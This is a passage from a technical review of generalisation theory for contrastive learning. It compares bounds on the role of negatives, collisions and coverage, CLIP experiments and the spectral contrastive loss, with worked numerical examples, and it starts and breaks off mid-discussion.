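The published proof uses the slope where the standard stability theorem uses the slope squared. With the square, the 8 in the exponent would become 12. The stated bound is still true, because Whiteley proves a smaller one by a different method.

Whiteley expands the logarithm of the sample average around the logarithm of the true average. The linear term is zero on average, which leaves a quadratic term proportional to the variance of the sample average, and that variance falls like 1/k. For R = 1, multiplying by T to match Li and colleagues' units, the result is

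C_∞(f) − C_k(f) ≤ T·(e^{2/T} − 1)²/(8k)

Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already obtained the 1/k rate with a Taylor expansion in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### How large the inner term is

The table gives the number that each bound divides by k, for R = 1. The last column keeps the true average in the denominator of the quadratic term, where Whiteley uses the smallest value it could take. The result is T·(e^{1/T} − e^{−1/T})²/(8k), which is the largest possible inner error to leading order for large k.

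| Temperature | Stability bound | Taylor bound | Worst case for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 5.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 million | 180 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10³⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 million |

With R = 1, the inner error cannot exceed 2, because the negatives' scores lie between −1 and 1. The stability bound is therefore informative only when k exceeds T·exp(8/T), which is about 3,000 at T = 1 and 5.5 × 10³³ at T = 0.1. For the bound to be informative with CLIP's 32,768 negatives, the temperature would have to be above about 0.75, which is outside the usual range.

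Li and colleagues attribute the exponential to standard arguments about slopes and curvature. They say they aimed to describe how the error scales, and they leave removing the exponential to future work. Better proofs can reduce the exponent, as the table shows, but Whiteley constructs an example in which some exponential dependence on 1/T remains as k grows.

The dependence comes from rare, difficult negatives. Suppose T = 0.1 and one negative in a million scores 1 while the rest score −1. Each rare negative contributes e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much to the inner average as an ordinary one, so together the rare negatives make up over 99% of that average. A sample of 1,000 negatives misses all of them 999 times out of 1,000, and the inner error is then about 0.62. A near-duplicate of the anchor in a large collection of images could have this effect.

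### When all anchors share the same negatives

Drawing separate negatives for each anchor would require an enormous amount of data, so Li and colleagues also study the case where all anchors share one set of k negatives, drawn independently of the n anchor-positive pairs. Sharing negatives makes the tuples dependent, so the proof splits the error differently. The outer error now comes from using the n pairs instead of all possible pairs, with the full population of negatives in both cases, and it still falls like 1/√n. The inner error is the average effect, over the n pairs, of using the k shared negatives instead of the full population.

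They bound this inner error by uniform convergence over encoders and over μ. Up to a numerical constant, it is at most

exp(4R²/T)·( R²·√(W·log(1 + 8kLR²)) + T·√log(n/δ) ) / √k

The rate slows from 1/k to 1/√k because errors no longer cancel across anchors. In the example with margins of 0 and 2, the loss computed from 100 negatives has a bias of about 0.003 and random fluctuations of about 0.08. If a million anchors each have their own 100 negatives, the fluctuations average out to less than 0.0001, leaving only the bias. The fluctuation stays at 0.08, however many anchors there are, if they all share the same 100 negatives and the same ones score highly against every anchor.

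The exponent is half as large as in the bound for separate negatives, but the error falls only like 1/√k, so reaching a given accuracy still takes a number of negatives proportional to exp(8R²/T). For the small network at T = 1, a million shared negatives give a value above 50, not counting the unstated constant.

### Where extra negatives stop helping

With separate negatives, the total bound has the form a/√n + b/k. Increasing k reduces only the second term, so it helps little once that term is smaller than the first. If a and b are similar in size, the two terms match at k ≈ √n, or about 3,700 negatives for 14 million anchors. With shared negatives, the bound has the form a/√n + b/√k, and the terms match at k ≈ n. Beyond that point, reducing the bound much further requires more anchors.

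These are statements about exponents, and the constants can shift the point where the two terms balance by many orders of magnitude. For the small network with a million anchors, the outer term is 48. The stability bound on the inner error falls to that value at about 125 negatives when T = 1, but at about 10³² when T = 0.1. The theorem therefore predicts how the saturation point grows with n at a fixed temperature, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of that point.

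### The best score is a density ratio

Li and colleagues judge an encoder by retrieval, the task of ranking items by their relevance to a query. Their measure A is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative for the same anchor, counting ties as half. This is the AUC averaged over anchors. An encoder that gives every item the same score has A = 0.5.

For an anchor x, let p⁺(y) and p⁻(y) be the probability densities of positives and negatives, and let s(x, y) be any score, of which f(x)·f(y) is one example. The score implies a distribution of positives:

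q(y) = p⁻(y)·exp(s(x, y)/T)/Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(s(x, y)/T) over negatives. Let C* be the lowest value of C_∞ over all score functions. Substituting q into the definition of C_∞ gives

C_∞(s) − C* = T·E_x KL(p⁺ ‖ q)

KL(p⁺ ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p⁺/q) over positives. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A score therefore minimises the contrastive risk exactly when q = p⁺, which means that

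s(x, y) = T·log( p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) ) + g(x)

The function g can be anything, since it shifts all the scores for one anchor equally and leaves their order unchanged.

Ranking by this density ratio also maximises A. If one of two items y and y′ is the positive and the other is the negative, the probability that y is the positive is proportional to p⁺(y)p⁻(y′), and the probability that y′ is the positive is proportional to p⁺(y′)p⁻(y). The first product is larger exactly when y has the higher ratio, so placing the item with the higher ratio first is more likely to be correct.

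### From excess risk to ranking errors

No trained encoder reaches C* exactly, so Li and colleagues also bound the retrieval shortfall of an imperfect score. If A* is the best possible value of A, then

A* − A(s) ≤ √( (2/T)·(C_∞(s) − C*) )

If s puts two items in the wrong order, the errors in the ratios q/p⁻ that it implies for them add up to at least the difference between their true ratios. Averaging over all pairs of items shows that the shortfall is at most the integral of |p⁺ − q|. Pinsker's inequality bounds that integral by √(2·KL(p⁺ ‖ q)), and the identity above converts the divergence into excess risk. The 2/T in the result only adjusts the units, because C_∞ contains a factor of T.

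The inequality holds but is loose in a small example. Let T = 1, and suppose an image has four possible captions, drawn as positives with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and as negatives with equal probability. The best possible A is 0.725. A constant score falls short of this by 0.225, while the inequality allows a shortfall of 0.94. A score that implies probabilities of 0.6 for the first caption and 0.133 for each of the others ranks the captions perfectly, so its shortfall is zero. Its excess risk is 0.022, for which the inequality allows a shortfall of 0.21.

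For a trained encoder, the excess risk is at most twice the largest gap between C_∞ and Ĉ over the class, plus an approximation error, the distance from C* to the best encoder in the class. If the gap falls like 1/√n, the bound on the shortfall falls like n^{−1/4} because of the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as many anchors. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 for the small network at T = 1 would take about 800 trillion anchors, even if the inner and approximation errors were zero.

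Lowering the temperature reduces the approximation error, which lets the risk come closer to C*, but it makes the bound on the inner error extremely large. Whiteley observes that, with representations of length 1, the ratio q/p⁻ cannot exceed e^{2/T}. Suppose an anchor has a single match among a million equally likely items, so that the true ratio is a million. At T = 1 the ratio implied by the score is at most 7.4, so the excess risk for this anchor is at least 11.8. The inequality then guarantees nothing, even for an encoder that always ranks the match first. At T = 0.1 the excess risk can fall to 0.0002, and the bound on the shortfall to 0.064.

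The guarantee also fails when positives and negatives never overlap. In the labelled-class version of the theory, negatives come only from other classes. If no input can belong to two classes, the density ratio is infinite for every positive and C* is minus infinity, so every encoder with bounded scores has infinite excess risk.

### Good retrieval without a good linear probe

The ranking guarantee concerns the order of scores between pairs of items, and the training pairs determine which items count as relevant. A linear probe has to separate labelled classes, but the labels do not appear in C_∞ when the pairs come from unlabelled data.

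The four-point encoder from the first section, which splits each class between two opposite points, shows how far retrieval and linear probing can diverge. Suppose positives always come from the anchor's own quarter of the data. At T = 0.1, the excess contrastive risk is about 0.00001, and no score function ranks better. This low excess risk reflects good retrieval of items from the same quarter. But any linear score that is positive at one point is negative at the opposite point, so the best linear probe classifies only half of the data correctly. Adding a constant term to the classifier would raise this to 75%.

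### Guarantees for zero-shot classification and for search

Oko and colleagues connect the same excess risk to classification without linear probes, using the concept of an approximate sufficient statistic. A classical sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that loses no relevant information, and they show that encoders with near-minimal CLIP loss come close to having this property. They apply the theory to zero-shot classification, image generators and vision-language models.

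A zero-shot classifier labels an image by comparing it with captions typical of each class, without training on labelled images. The distribution q over captions implies a probability for each class. In the theorem as Li and colleagues restate it, T times the divergence between the true class probabilities and the implied ones is at most the excess contrastive risk. This holds because grouping captions into classes cannot increase the divergence between two distributions.

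This argument requires the image and its class to be independent given the caption. The condition holds if the caption determines the class, as "a photo of a beagle" does when the classes are dog breeds. It fails for "our dog in the garden", because the image contains information about the breed that the caption lacks. Li and colleagues combine the result with their bound for shared negatives, so the guaranteed error approaches the approximation error at a rate of 1/√n + 1/√k.

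Whiteley studies a search over k new items that picks each one with probability proportional to exp(score/T). The comparison is an ideal search that picks items in proportion to p⁺/p⁻. For the loss without the "1 +", and before multiplying by T, the expected cross-entropy between the two searches differs from the contrastive risk with k negatives by at most

(4/(Tk))·E[(p⁺/p⁻)²]

where the average is over anchors and negatives. This bound has no exponential in 1/T, but it becomes large when positives are very specific. For one match among a million items, the average is a million, and at T = 0.1 the bound is 40 million divided by k. With the usual logistic loss, the term log(1 + e^{2/T}/k) returns. The result also assumes that every positive is something the data distribution could have produced, which may fail for heavily blurred or rotated copies of an image. Whiteley proves it only for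 searches over exactly as many items as there are negatives in a training tuple.

To bound the sampling gap, Whiteley replaces the largest change among the k negatives with a type of average over them. The resulting complexity term is at most of order √(W/n)/T, up to logarithms, and depends on k only through the average size of the negative inputs. The term therefore approaches a fixed value as k grows, even if the inputs are unbounded. As T falls, the average gives more weight to the largest inputs and moves back towards the maximum. Whiteley acknowledges that the bound may be vacuous for wide or deep networks unless n is very large.

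### The CLIP test

Li and colleagues tested the predicted role of negatives by training CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million image–caption pairs. For each size, they drew the negatives from a random subset containing 1%, 10%, 40%, 70% or 100% of the pairs. Every image was an anchor against all the captions in the subset, and every caption was an anchor against all the subset's images. Each run processed 320 million samples, about 53 passes through the smallest dataset and 23 through the largest. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, and how often the top result was correct in image and caption retrieval on the MSCOCO and Flickr collections.

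Scores rose with the number of negatives, k, and then levelled off. Li and colleagues report that this happened at a value of k between √n and n, closer to n. Since their theorem for shared negatives predicts levelling off at k ≈ n, they infer that the error in practice falls faster than 1/√k.

A faster rate is plausible for nearly optimal encoders. When anchors share negatives, averaging over anchors leaves a fluctuation only if some negatives have more weight on average than others. At the best possible score, the weight of caption y for image x is p⁺(y)/p⁻(y). This weight averages to 1 over all images for every caption, because the overall distribution of captions is the average of their distributions given each image. The leading fluctuation then cancels, so the inner error of a nearly optimal encoder should fall like 1/k even with shared negatives. The theorem cannot use this cancellation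 because it must hold for every encoder in the class.

The experiment is too coarse to confirm either rate. For n = 14 million pairs, √n is about 3,700, but the smallest subset contains 140,000 pairs, so any observed saturation point had to lie between √n and n. When n increases from 6 to 14 million pairs, a saturation point proportional to n would grow 2.3-fold and one proportional to √n would grow 1.5-fold. Five widely spaced subset sizes can hardly detect that difference.

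The test also measured downstream scores rather than the gap between Ĉ and C_∞, and scores could level off for other reasons, such as the fixed amount of training. The negatives came from the same pairs as the anchors and positives, whereas the theorem assumes an independent set. The results support the advice that a larger pool of negatives helps up to a point, but they do not measure the size of any term in the bound.

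## Whether more negatives tighten or loosen the link to classification

The 2019 transfer bound gets worse as the number of negatives k grows, and Arora and colleagues concluded that too many negatives can hurt. Meanwhile, practitioners were training with thousands of negatives and getting better accuracy. Between February 2021 and May 2022, four papers addressed this conflict, each with a different answer.

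All four concern the surrogate gap, so every risk in this section is an exact expectation. They also fix the downstream task, so that the mean classifier always chooses among all m latent classes, whereas in the 2019 analysis the number of classes in the task depended on k. D_all(f) is the mean classifier's expected logistic loss, with the natural logarithm. An anchor and its positives are independent draws from the same class unless stated otherwise, and the m classes are equally likely.

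Two probabilities recur in the proofs. The chance of at least one collision is τ_k = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. The coverage v is the chance that the anchor and the k negatives together include all m classes. Their values for ten classes are below.

| Negatives k | At least one collision | All ten classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.9998 |

With ten equally likely classes, it takes about 29 draws on average to include every class. A tuple of that size has 28 negatives, and the chance that at least one of them shares the anchor's class is already 95%. Any number of negatives k large enough to make it likely that a tuple includes all ten classes therefore makes such a collision almost certain.

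### Negatives as coupons

A collector who receives random coupons needs far more than m of them to complete a set of m. Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, apply this classical problem to the classes in a tuple. A tuple that covers all the classes poses the full classification task, so its contrastive loss should say something about D_all. Their bound is

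C(f) ≥ ½ [ v·D_all(f) + (1 − v)·D_part(f) + E log(1 + Col) ]

where Col is the number of colliding negatives and D_part is the average loss on tasks with some classes missing. The factor ½ has a simple origin. After Jensen's inequality, each colliding negative has a margin of zero, so the loss on a tuple is at least log(1 + Col). It is also at least the classification loss over the distinct classes in the tuple, and hence at least the average of the two. Dropping D_part and rearranging gives

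D_all(f) ≤ (2C(f) − E log(1 + Col)) / v

Unlike in the 2019 bound, tuples with collisions can still be used. With ten classes and 32 negatives, only 3.4% of tuples are free of collisions, but 72% cover every class. However, the bound is infinite when k + 1 is less than m, even though contrastive learning works to some extent with few negatives.

Nozawa and Sato study positives made by altering the anchor image, which adds a correction term to the bound. In their experiments, this term was about −1.2 on CIFAR-10 and −1.0 on CIFAR-100, and it hardly changed with k.

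They trained an 18-layer network on each dataset and then fitted a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 77.1% with 31 negatives to 84.1% with 511. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 42.0% with 127 negatives to 46.6% with 1,023. Practitioners usually discard the last few layers after contrastive training. With those layers removed, the gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 57.9% to 59.5%.

These gains are consistent with the claim that more negatives help, but they do not follow coverage closely. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.8 points between 127 and 511 negatives, although coverage is already practically complete at 127. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 1.6 points between 127 and 255 negatives, with coverage practically zero at both. The learning rate also increased in proportion to k + 1, so k was not the only thing that changed. The bound does not fall as accuracy improves, either. Rearranging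 the reported values for CIFAR-10 gives an upper bound on the mean classifier's loss of about 6.4 at 127 negatives and 7.7 at 511, while the actual loss stayed near 1.8.

### Coverage against collision

*Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* keeps the collision penalty and adds a separate factor for coverage. Its bound also works for small k:

D_all(f) ≤ (2/(1 − τ_k)) · ⌈2(m − 1)H/k⌉ · (C(f) − E log(1 + Col))

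Here H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(m − 1), and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

The first step of the proof excludes tuples with a collision, which produces the factor 1/(1 − τ_k). If k negatives are too few to cover the other m − 1 classes, the proof uses several independent batches of k. The sum of the losses on these batches is at least the loss on all their negatives together. With 2(m − 1)H negatives in total, twice the average number a coupon collector needs, the batches cover all the other classes with probability at least one half. The number of batches and this probability give the remaining factors.

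More negatives reduce the number of batches but increase the collision penalty. Ignoring the rounding, their product is smallest at k = 1/log(m/(m − 1)) negatives, which is 9.5 for ten classes and close to m in general. A refined version of the theorem includes the within-class spread s(f), and the factor multiplying s(f) is smallest at about half that number of negatives.

A minimum in an upper bound may exist only because the proof is loose, so the paper also constructs an example with two encoders. Each class has two equally likely inputs. Encoder f₁ merges the classes in pairs and maps each pair to its own unit vector, perpendicular to the others. Encoder f₂ gives every class its own direction, but maps one of the class's inputs to a vector of length 1 + ε and the other to a vector of length 1 − ε. The mean classifier makes no errors with f₂, but with f₁ it cannot distinguish the two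 classes in a pair.

With 40 classes, ε = 0.35 and the hinge loss, the contrastive risks are:

| Negatives k | f₁ (merged classes) | f₂ (separate classes) | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | f₁ |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | f₂ |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.85 | f₂ |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.12 | f₁ |

With one negative, a tuple rarely contains an input from the anchor's partner class, so merging classes adds little to f₁'s loss. With 100 negatives, most tuples contain several inputs from the anchor's own class, and f₂'s uneven lengths increase its loss. If the encoder class contains only f₁ and f₂, training selects the better one only when k is between 10 and 67, so either too few or too many negatives will select the worse one.

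### The exact minimiser

*Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath, 2022) studies encoders flexible enough to represent any function into the unit sphere. If the classes do not overlap and are equally likely, the same encoder minimises the contrastive risk for every number of negatives k and every temperature.

The proof starts with any encoder and replaces the representations of all inputs in a class with that of one input picked at random from the class. Averaged over the random pick, this cannot raise the contrastive risk. Positives from the class now have a score of 1, the highest possible for unit vectors. For anchors from other classes, different negatives from this class become copies of a single random one, which on average does not increase the logistic or hinge loss. Repeating the step for each class reduces the encoder to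 one vector u_c per class.

The next step averages over all ways of assigning these vectors to the classes. By Jensen's inequality, an encoder with the same inner product a between every two classes does at least as well. The squared length of the sum of the vectors cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖Σ u_c‖² = m + m(m − 1)a

and a is at least −1/(m − 1). The lowest a gives the largest margins, so the best encoder has exactly this value. For three classes, it places three vectors at 120° to each other. The dimension d must be at least m − 1 for such an arrangement to exist.

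Neither step depends on k. For ten classes and T = 1, every margin without a collision is 10/9, and D_all is log(1 + 9e^(−10/9)) ≈ 1.38. The mean classifier makes no errors for any number of negatives. The encoders f₁ and f₂ do not contradict this result, since neither is the minimiser over all encoders and f₂ does not have constant length.

When classes have unequal probabilities, Awasthi and colleagues only conjecture that the minimiser's downstream loss never rises with the number of negatives, k. They computed minimisers numerically for three to nine classes with random class probabilities. The loss fell throughout the range of k in 22 of 28 settings and rose in places in the other six. They suspect numerical error caused the rises. These results give the conjecture some support, but six exceptions in 28 leave it quite uncertain.

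Networks were also trained on pairs of CIFAR images with the same label. On CIFAR-100, the average cosine between two class means was 0.003, close to the predicted −0.01. But the classes did not collapse to single points. A typical representation was about 42° from its class mean, and accuracy was only 64.8%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steadily from k = 1 to k = 512. The theorem predicts no change, so the improvement must come from something it leaves out, such as finite data, the limits of the network or incomplete optimisation.

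### Bounds from above and below

Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, return to bounds for every encoder, but replace the large multipliers with additive terms. If no representation is longer than R, then

D_all(f) ≤ C(f) + log(m/k) + 2 log cosh(R²)

D_all(f) ≥ C(f) + log(mk/(k + 1)²) − 2 log cosh(R²)

where cosh(t) = (e^t + e^(−t))/2. The term log(m/k) mostly corrects for a difference in scale. The contrastive loss adds up exponentials over k negatives, whereas the classification loss adds them up over m classes, so the contrastive loss grows like log k even for an ideal encoder.

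The cosh term comes from using Jensen's inequality in both directions. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in the scores, so Jensen's inequality allows single inputs to be replaced by class averages, but averaging over the sampled classes needs the opposite inequality. Bao and colleagues therefore switch to a concave function, the negative of the same expression with all scores negated, and switch back after averaging over the classes. For N scores between −R² and R², the two functions differ by at least 2 log N and at most 2 log N + 2 log cosh(R²).

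The distance between the upper and lower bounds is 4 log cosh(R²) + 2 log(1 + 1/k), where k is the number of negatives. With R = 1, it is 3.12 for one negative, 1.93 for ten and 1.76 for a hundred. The paper describes this distance as shrinking at the rate 1/k, but only the second term shrinks, so the distance approaches 1.74 as k grows. Temperature affects the distance more than k does. With R²/T in place of R², the distance is at least 37 at T = 0.1.

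Together the two bounds imply that, for R = 1 and large k, the encoder with the lowest contrastive risk has a downstream loss at most 1.74 above that of any other encoder. With ten classes, the ideal encoder's loss is 1.38, so the guaranteed upper limit is 3.11, which is higher than the loss of an encoder that maps everything to the origin (log 10 ≈ 2.30). Li and colleagues criticise surrogate-gap results for relating the two losses without showing that minimising the contrastive loss also minimises the downstream loss.

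For large k, a shorter argument gives a better upper bound. If we use all possible negatives instead of k sampled ones, Jensen's inequality goes in the direction we need at every step, so D_all(f) ≤ C_∞(f) + log m. Switching back to k negatives adds at most (e² − 1)²/(8k) ≈ 5.1/k when R = T = 1, by the second-order Taylor bound on the logarithm from the previous section. Hence D_all(f) ≤ C(f) + log(m/k) + 5.1/k. At T = 0.1, the constant is too large for this bound to be useful at any realistic k.

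### Four bounds on the same encoder

The next table applies the bounds to the exact minimiser for ten classes, with R = T = 1. The minimiser's contrastive risk is 0.33 for k = 1, 1.59 for k = 10 and 3.70 for k = 100. The 2019 row uses that bound as Bao and colleagues converted it for the ten-class task.

| Bound on D_all | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 bound | infinite | 1,500 | 51,000 |
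| Coverage bound | infinite | 1,300 | 5.0 |
| Coverage–collision bound | 29 | 35 | 100,000 |
| Two-sided bound, upper | 3.50 | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| Two-sided bound, lower | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Actual loss | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The coverage–collision bound increases more than 3,000-fold while the encoder, its accuracy and its downstream loss stay the same. An upper bound that rises with k is therefore not evidence that performance falls. With these norms, the loss cannot exceed 4.21, so every multiplicative bound in the table is vacuous. The coverage bound comes closest, but it never falls below 4.5 for this encoder and grows like log k beyond about 50 negatives. The shorter argument gives 2.10 for k = 10 and 1.45 for k = 100, which is close to the actual loss.

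Much of the collision penalty arises because the coverage–collision proof discards useful negatives. With ten equal classes, a tuple with 100 negatives contains about ten collisions and 90 negatives from other classes, but the proof counts only the collisions. Awasthi and colleagues keep the other negatives, using the fact that at least half of all tuples have no more collisions than the average. Their multiplier settles at 4 once k passes about 50, whereas the earlier multiplier grows exponentially. The bound still rises slowly, to 15 at k = 100, because the multiplier applies to a contrastive risk that grows like log k.

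Even knowing the loss exactly would not guarantee any accuracy in this example. A misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the error rate is at most D_all/0.69. With R = T = 1 and ten classes, no encoder's loss can fall below 0.80, so this bound on the error rate exceeds 100%. At T = 0.1, the minimiser's loss is about 0.0001, low enough to guarantee near-perfect accuracy, but the two-sided upper bound then adds 18.6 to the contrastive risk before the log(m/k) correction.

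The results also differ in which encoders they describe. All four papers prove inequalities that hold for every encoder, but the main theorem of Awasthi and colleagues describes only the exact minimiser over all functions, which training may not reach. The two-encoder example also concerns a minimiser, but within a class so restricted that the minimiser changes with k. A real network is somewhere between these two cases, and the theorems don't establish where.

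### What happens to accuracy

The effect of the number of negatives, k, is hard to measure because most training code uses the other examples in a batch as negatives. With B positive pairs in a batch, each anchor has 2B − 2 negatives, so increasing k also means increasing the batch size. *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* separates the two by choosing k negatives at random from a batch of fixed size.

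On the Wikipedia sentences of Wiki-3029, with B = 1,000, accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives and fell slightly after a maximum. The best k grew with the number of classes, as the theory predicts, but the growth was slow and did not follow the predicted k ≈ m. Larger batches helped even when k stayed fixed. Using the labels to exclude colliding negatives improved accuracy by 1.5% for 200 classes and 1,000 negatives, and removed most of the decline at large k. This is the most direct evidence that collisions do some harm. A small decline remained without collisions, possibly because training becomes less stable.

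The image results were less regular. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy with same-class positives was nearly the same for every k and batch size. On CIFAR-10 with same-class positives, smaller batches gave higher accuracy. When the positives were altered copies of one image, accuracy tended to rise with both k and batch size.

Bao and colleagues also used same-class positives and a fixed batch size, with 4 to 512 negatives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell as the number of negatives increased, although the supervised loss hardly changed. On Wiki-3029, accuracy rose or levelled off. On CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues found the opposite, a steady rise. Training length may explain part of the conflict, since one group trained for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) and the other for 400. On CIFAR-100, runs with four negatives were far behind after 200 epochs but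 had caught up considerably by the end. Also, only Bao and colleagues applied random crops and colour changes to the images.

Awasthi and colleagues note that the declines in earlier work were only one or two percentage points and may be noise. Together, the experiments give no reason to expect the exponential damage in the collision bounds. They support a modest benefit from more negatives in short training runs, and possibly a small harm from collisions when there are few classes.

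### Results from 2026

Recent work separates the number of negatives from the batch size more completely. Li and colleagues point out that existing algorithms can contrast each anchor with a whole pool of negatives while processing only a small batch at each step. The levelling-off in their CLIP experiments fits the two-sided bounds better than the claim that the best k is near the number of classes.

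When labels are available, collisions still increase the amount of data needed. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* studies a contrastive risk that excludes colliding negatives, and estimates it by combining the ordinary risk, where collisions may occur, with the risk of tuples that have one forced collision. Apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the encoder class, the number of labelled examples needed grows like k/(1 − τ_k)².

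With ten equal classes, this factor is 82 for ten negatives and 140 billion for a hundred. With 10,000 equal classes and a hundred negatives, it is 102. The paper also analyses an estimator that handles each class separately and needs a number of examples proportional to the larger of k and the number of classes. For a hundred negatives, this estimator needs far fewer examples with ten classes, where its factor is 100, but far more with 10,000 classes. Both estimators target the same risk, so here too the exponential growth in examples due to collisions comes from one method of estimation.

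## Positive pairs made by augmenting one image

In image training, the anchor and its positive are usually two random alterations, or views, of one photograph, such as a crop and a recoloured copy. Because these views are not independent draws from a class, the Jensen step of the 2019 proof produces only the average over views of that photograph, not the class average μ_c. An encoder can reach a low contrastive risk by separating photographs, without grouping them by class.

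The theories that replace the Jensen argument rely on the fact that two photographs of one class can have nearly identical views. Crops of two different cars may both show little more than a wheel. Training pulls the representations of each car's views together, so if the two wheel crops have the same representation, it also pulls the two cars' representations together.

### The augmentation graph and the spectral loss

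HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, express this idea as a graph. Its vertices are all the views that any image in the population could produce. The weight of the edge between views x and x′ is the probability that a random positive pair consists of exactly these two:

w_xx′ = E_x̄ [ A(x|x̄) · A(x′|x̄) ]

Here x̄ is a random original image and A(x|x̄) is the probability that augmentation turns it into x. The total weight at x, written w_x, is the probability of drawing that view. The normalised matrix Ā of the graph has entries w_xx′/√(w_x w_x′). Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … lie between 0 and 1, and the value 1 occurs once for each connected component of the graph.

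The spectral loss needs only one negative per anchor:

C_spec(f) = −2 E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)·f(x⁻))² ]

It rewards high scores for positive pairs and penalises any score far from zero for negative pairs. To see what minimises it, let F be the matrix whose row for view x is √w_x · f(x). Then

‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = Σ ( w_xx′/√(w_x w_x′) − √(w_x w_x′) · f(x)·f(x′) )²

= constant − 2 Σ w_xx′ f(x)·f(x′) + Σ w_x w_x′ (f(x)·f(x′))²

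The first sum in the second line is an average over positive pairs, because w_xx′ is the probability of the pair. The second is an average over independently drawn pairs, which are the negatives. The expression therefore equals the spectral loss C_spec(f) plus a constant, so minimising the loss means factorising Ā as accurately as possible in d dimensions.

By a classical theorem on low-rank approximation, the best F consists of the eigenvectors for the d largest eigenvalues, each scaled by √λᵢ, up to a rotation. A linear probe can undo the scaling and the rotation. The remaining factor √w_x multiplies all the class scores of a view equally, so it doesn't change the prediction.

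The loss also works in practice. After 800 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, HaoChen and colleagues obtained a linear-probe accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR, a widely used method with a logistic contrastive loss. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 66.2% and 63.9%.

### Label disagreement and connectivity

The bound depends on two properties of the graph. The label disagreement α is an upper limit on the error of the best classifier that sees a single view and predicts the class of the original image. It is small when images of different classes rarely produce the same view. The second property is how well the graph is connected, which the eigenvalues measure. For an exact minimiser of the spectral loss, two results in the paper's appendix combine to give

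probe error on a random view ≤ 4α/(1 − λ_{d+1}) + 8α

For two classes, the proof runs as follows. Let g(x) be the label, 0 or 1, that the best classifier gives to view x. If the two views in a positive pair get different labels, at least one label is wrong, so this happens with probability at most 2α. Now write g as a combination of the eigenvectors with coefficients bᵢ. The probability of disagreement equals 2 Σ (1 − λᵢ) bᵢ², so the coefficients beyond the first d satisfy

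Σ_{i>d} bᵢ² ≤ α/(1 − λ_{d+1})

The encoder supplies the first d eigenvectors, and a linear probe can combine them to represent all of g except the part outside their span. The mean squared size of that part is at most α/(1 − λ_{d+1}). Most of the constants come from converting squared error into classification error.

The main theorem replaces the eigenvalue with a more intuitive measure. The conductance of a group of views is the probability that the positive of a random member falls outside the group. Split all the views into j groups so that the largest conductance is as small as possible, and call that value h_j. If d is at least twice the number of classes, the probe error is at most of order

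α · log d / h²_{⌊d/2⌋}

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If the views form fewer than d/2 well-connected clusters, any split into ⌊d/2⌋ groups must cut through a cluster, which keeps h from being small. A class may consist of several clusters, such as the breeds of dog, and any labelling that keeps each cluster whole works. The theorem is more flexible here than the latent-class model, in which the downstream classes must be the latent classes themselves.

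HaoChen and colleagues verify both conditions for artificial data, in which a smooth map transforms a mixture of normal distributions and augmentation adds slight noise. The class centres can be much closer together than the typical distance between points in the same class, so grouping points by distance alone would fail. The theorem still guarantees a small error, because chains of neighbouring points link the points within each class.

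### Two cars and two pens

A graph built from four equally likely images, two of cars and two of pens, illustrates how the bound behaves. With probability p, augmentation turns an image into a close-up that is identical for both images in its class. With probability q, it produces a blank patch common to all four images. Otherwise, it produces a full view unique to that image. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 1, 1 − q, and 1 − p − q, the last of which occurs twice. The eigenvector for 1 − q separates cars from pens, while the two for 1 − p − q separate the two cars from each other and the two pens from each other.

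Let d = 2 and q = 0. With p = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Up to rotation, the best encoder maps every car view to (√2, 0) and every pen view to (0, √2). The bound is zero, and the probe makes no errors.

With p = 0, no two images share a view and all four eigenvalues are 1. The encoder above still has the lowest possible loss, −2, but so does one that groups the first car with the first pen and the second car with the second pen. So does a scaled copy of the four-point encoder from the first section. A linear probe on either of these last two encoders classifies only half of the views correctly. Label disagreement is still zero, but 1 − λ₃ is also zero, so the bound is undefined. Four dimensions would give each image its own axis and let a probe separate the classes, but a label for one car would carry no information about the other. A larger set of unconnected images would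 need one dimension per image.

In the next table, blank patches have probability q = 0.02, so α = 0.01. The last column shows how much the loss of the encoder that groups each car with a pen exceeds the minimum.

| Probability p of a shared close-up | λ₃ | Bound on probe error | Actual probe error at the minimum | Extra loss of the useless encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
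| 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
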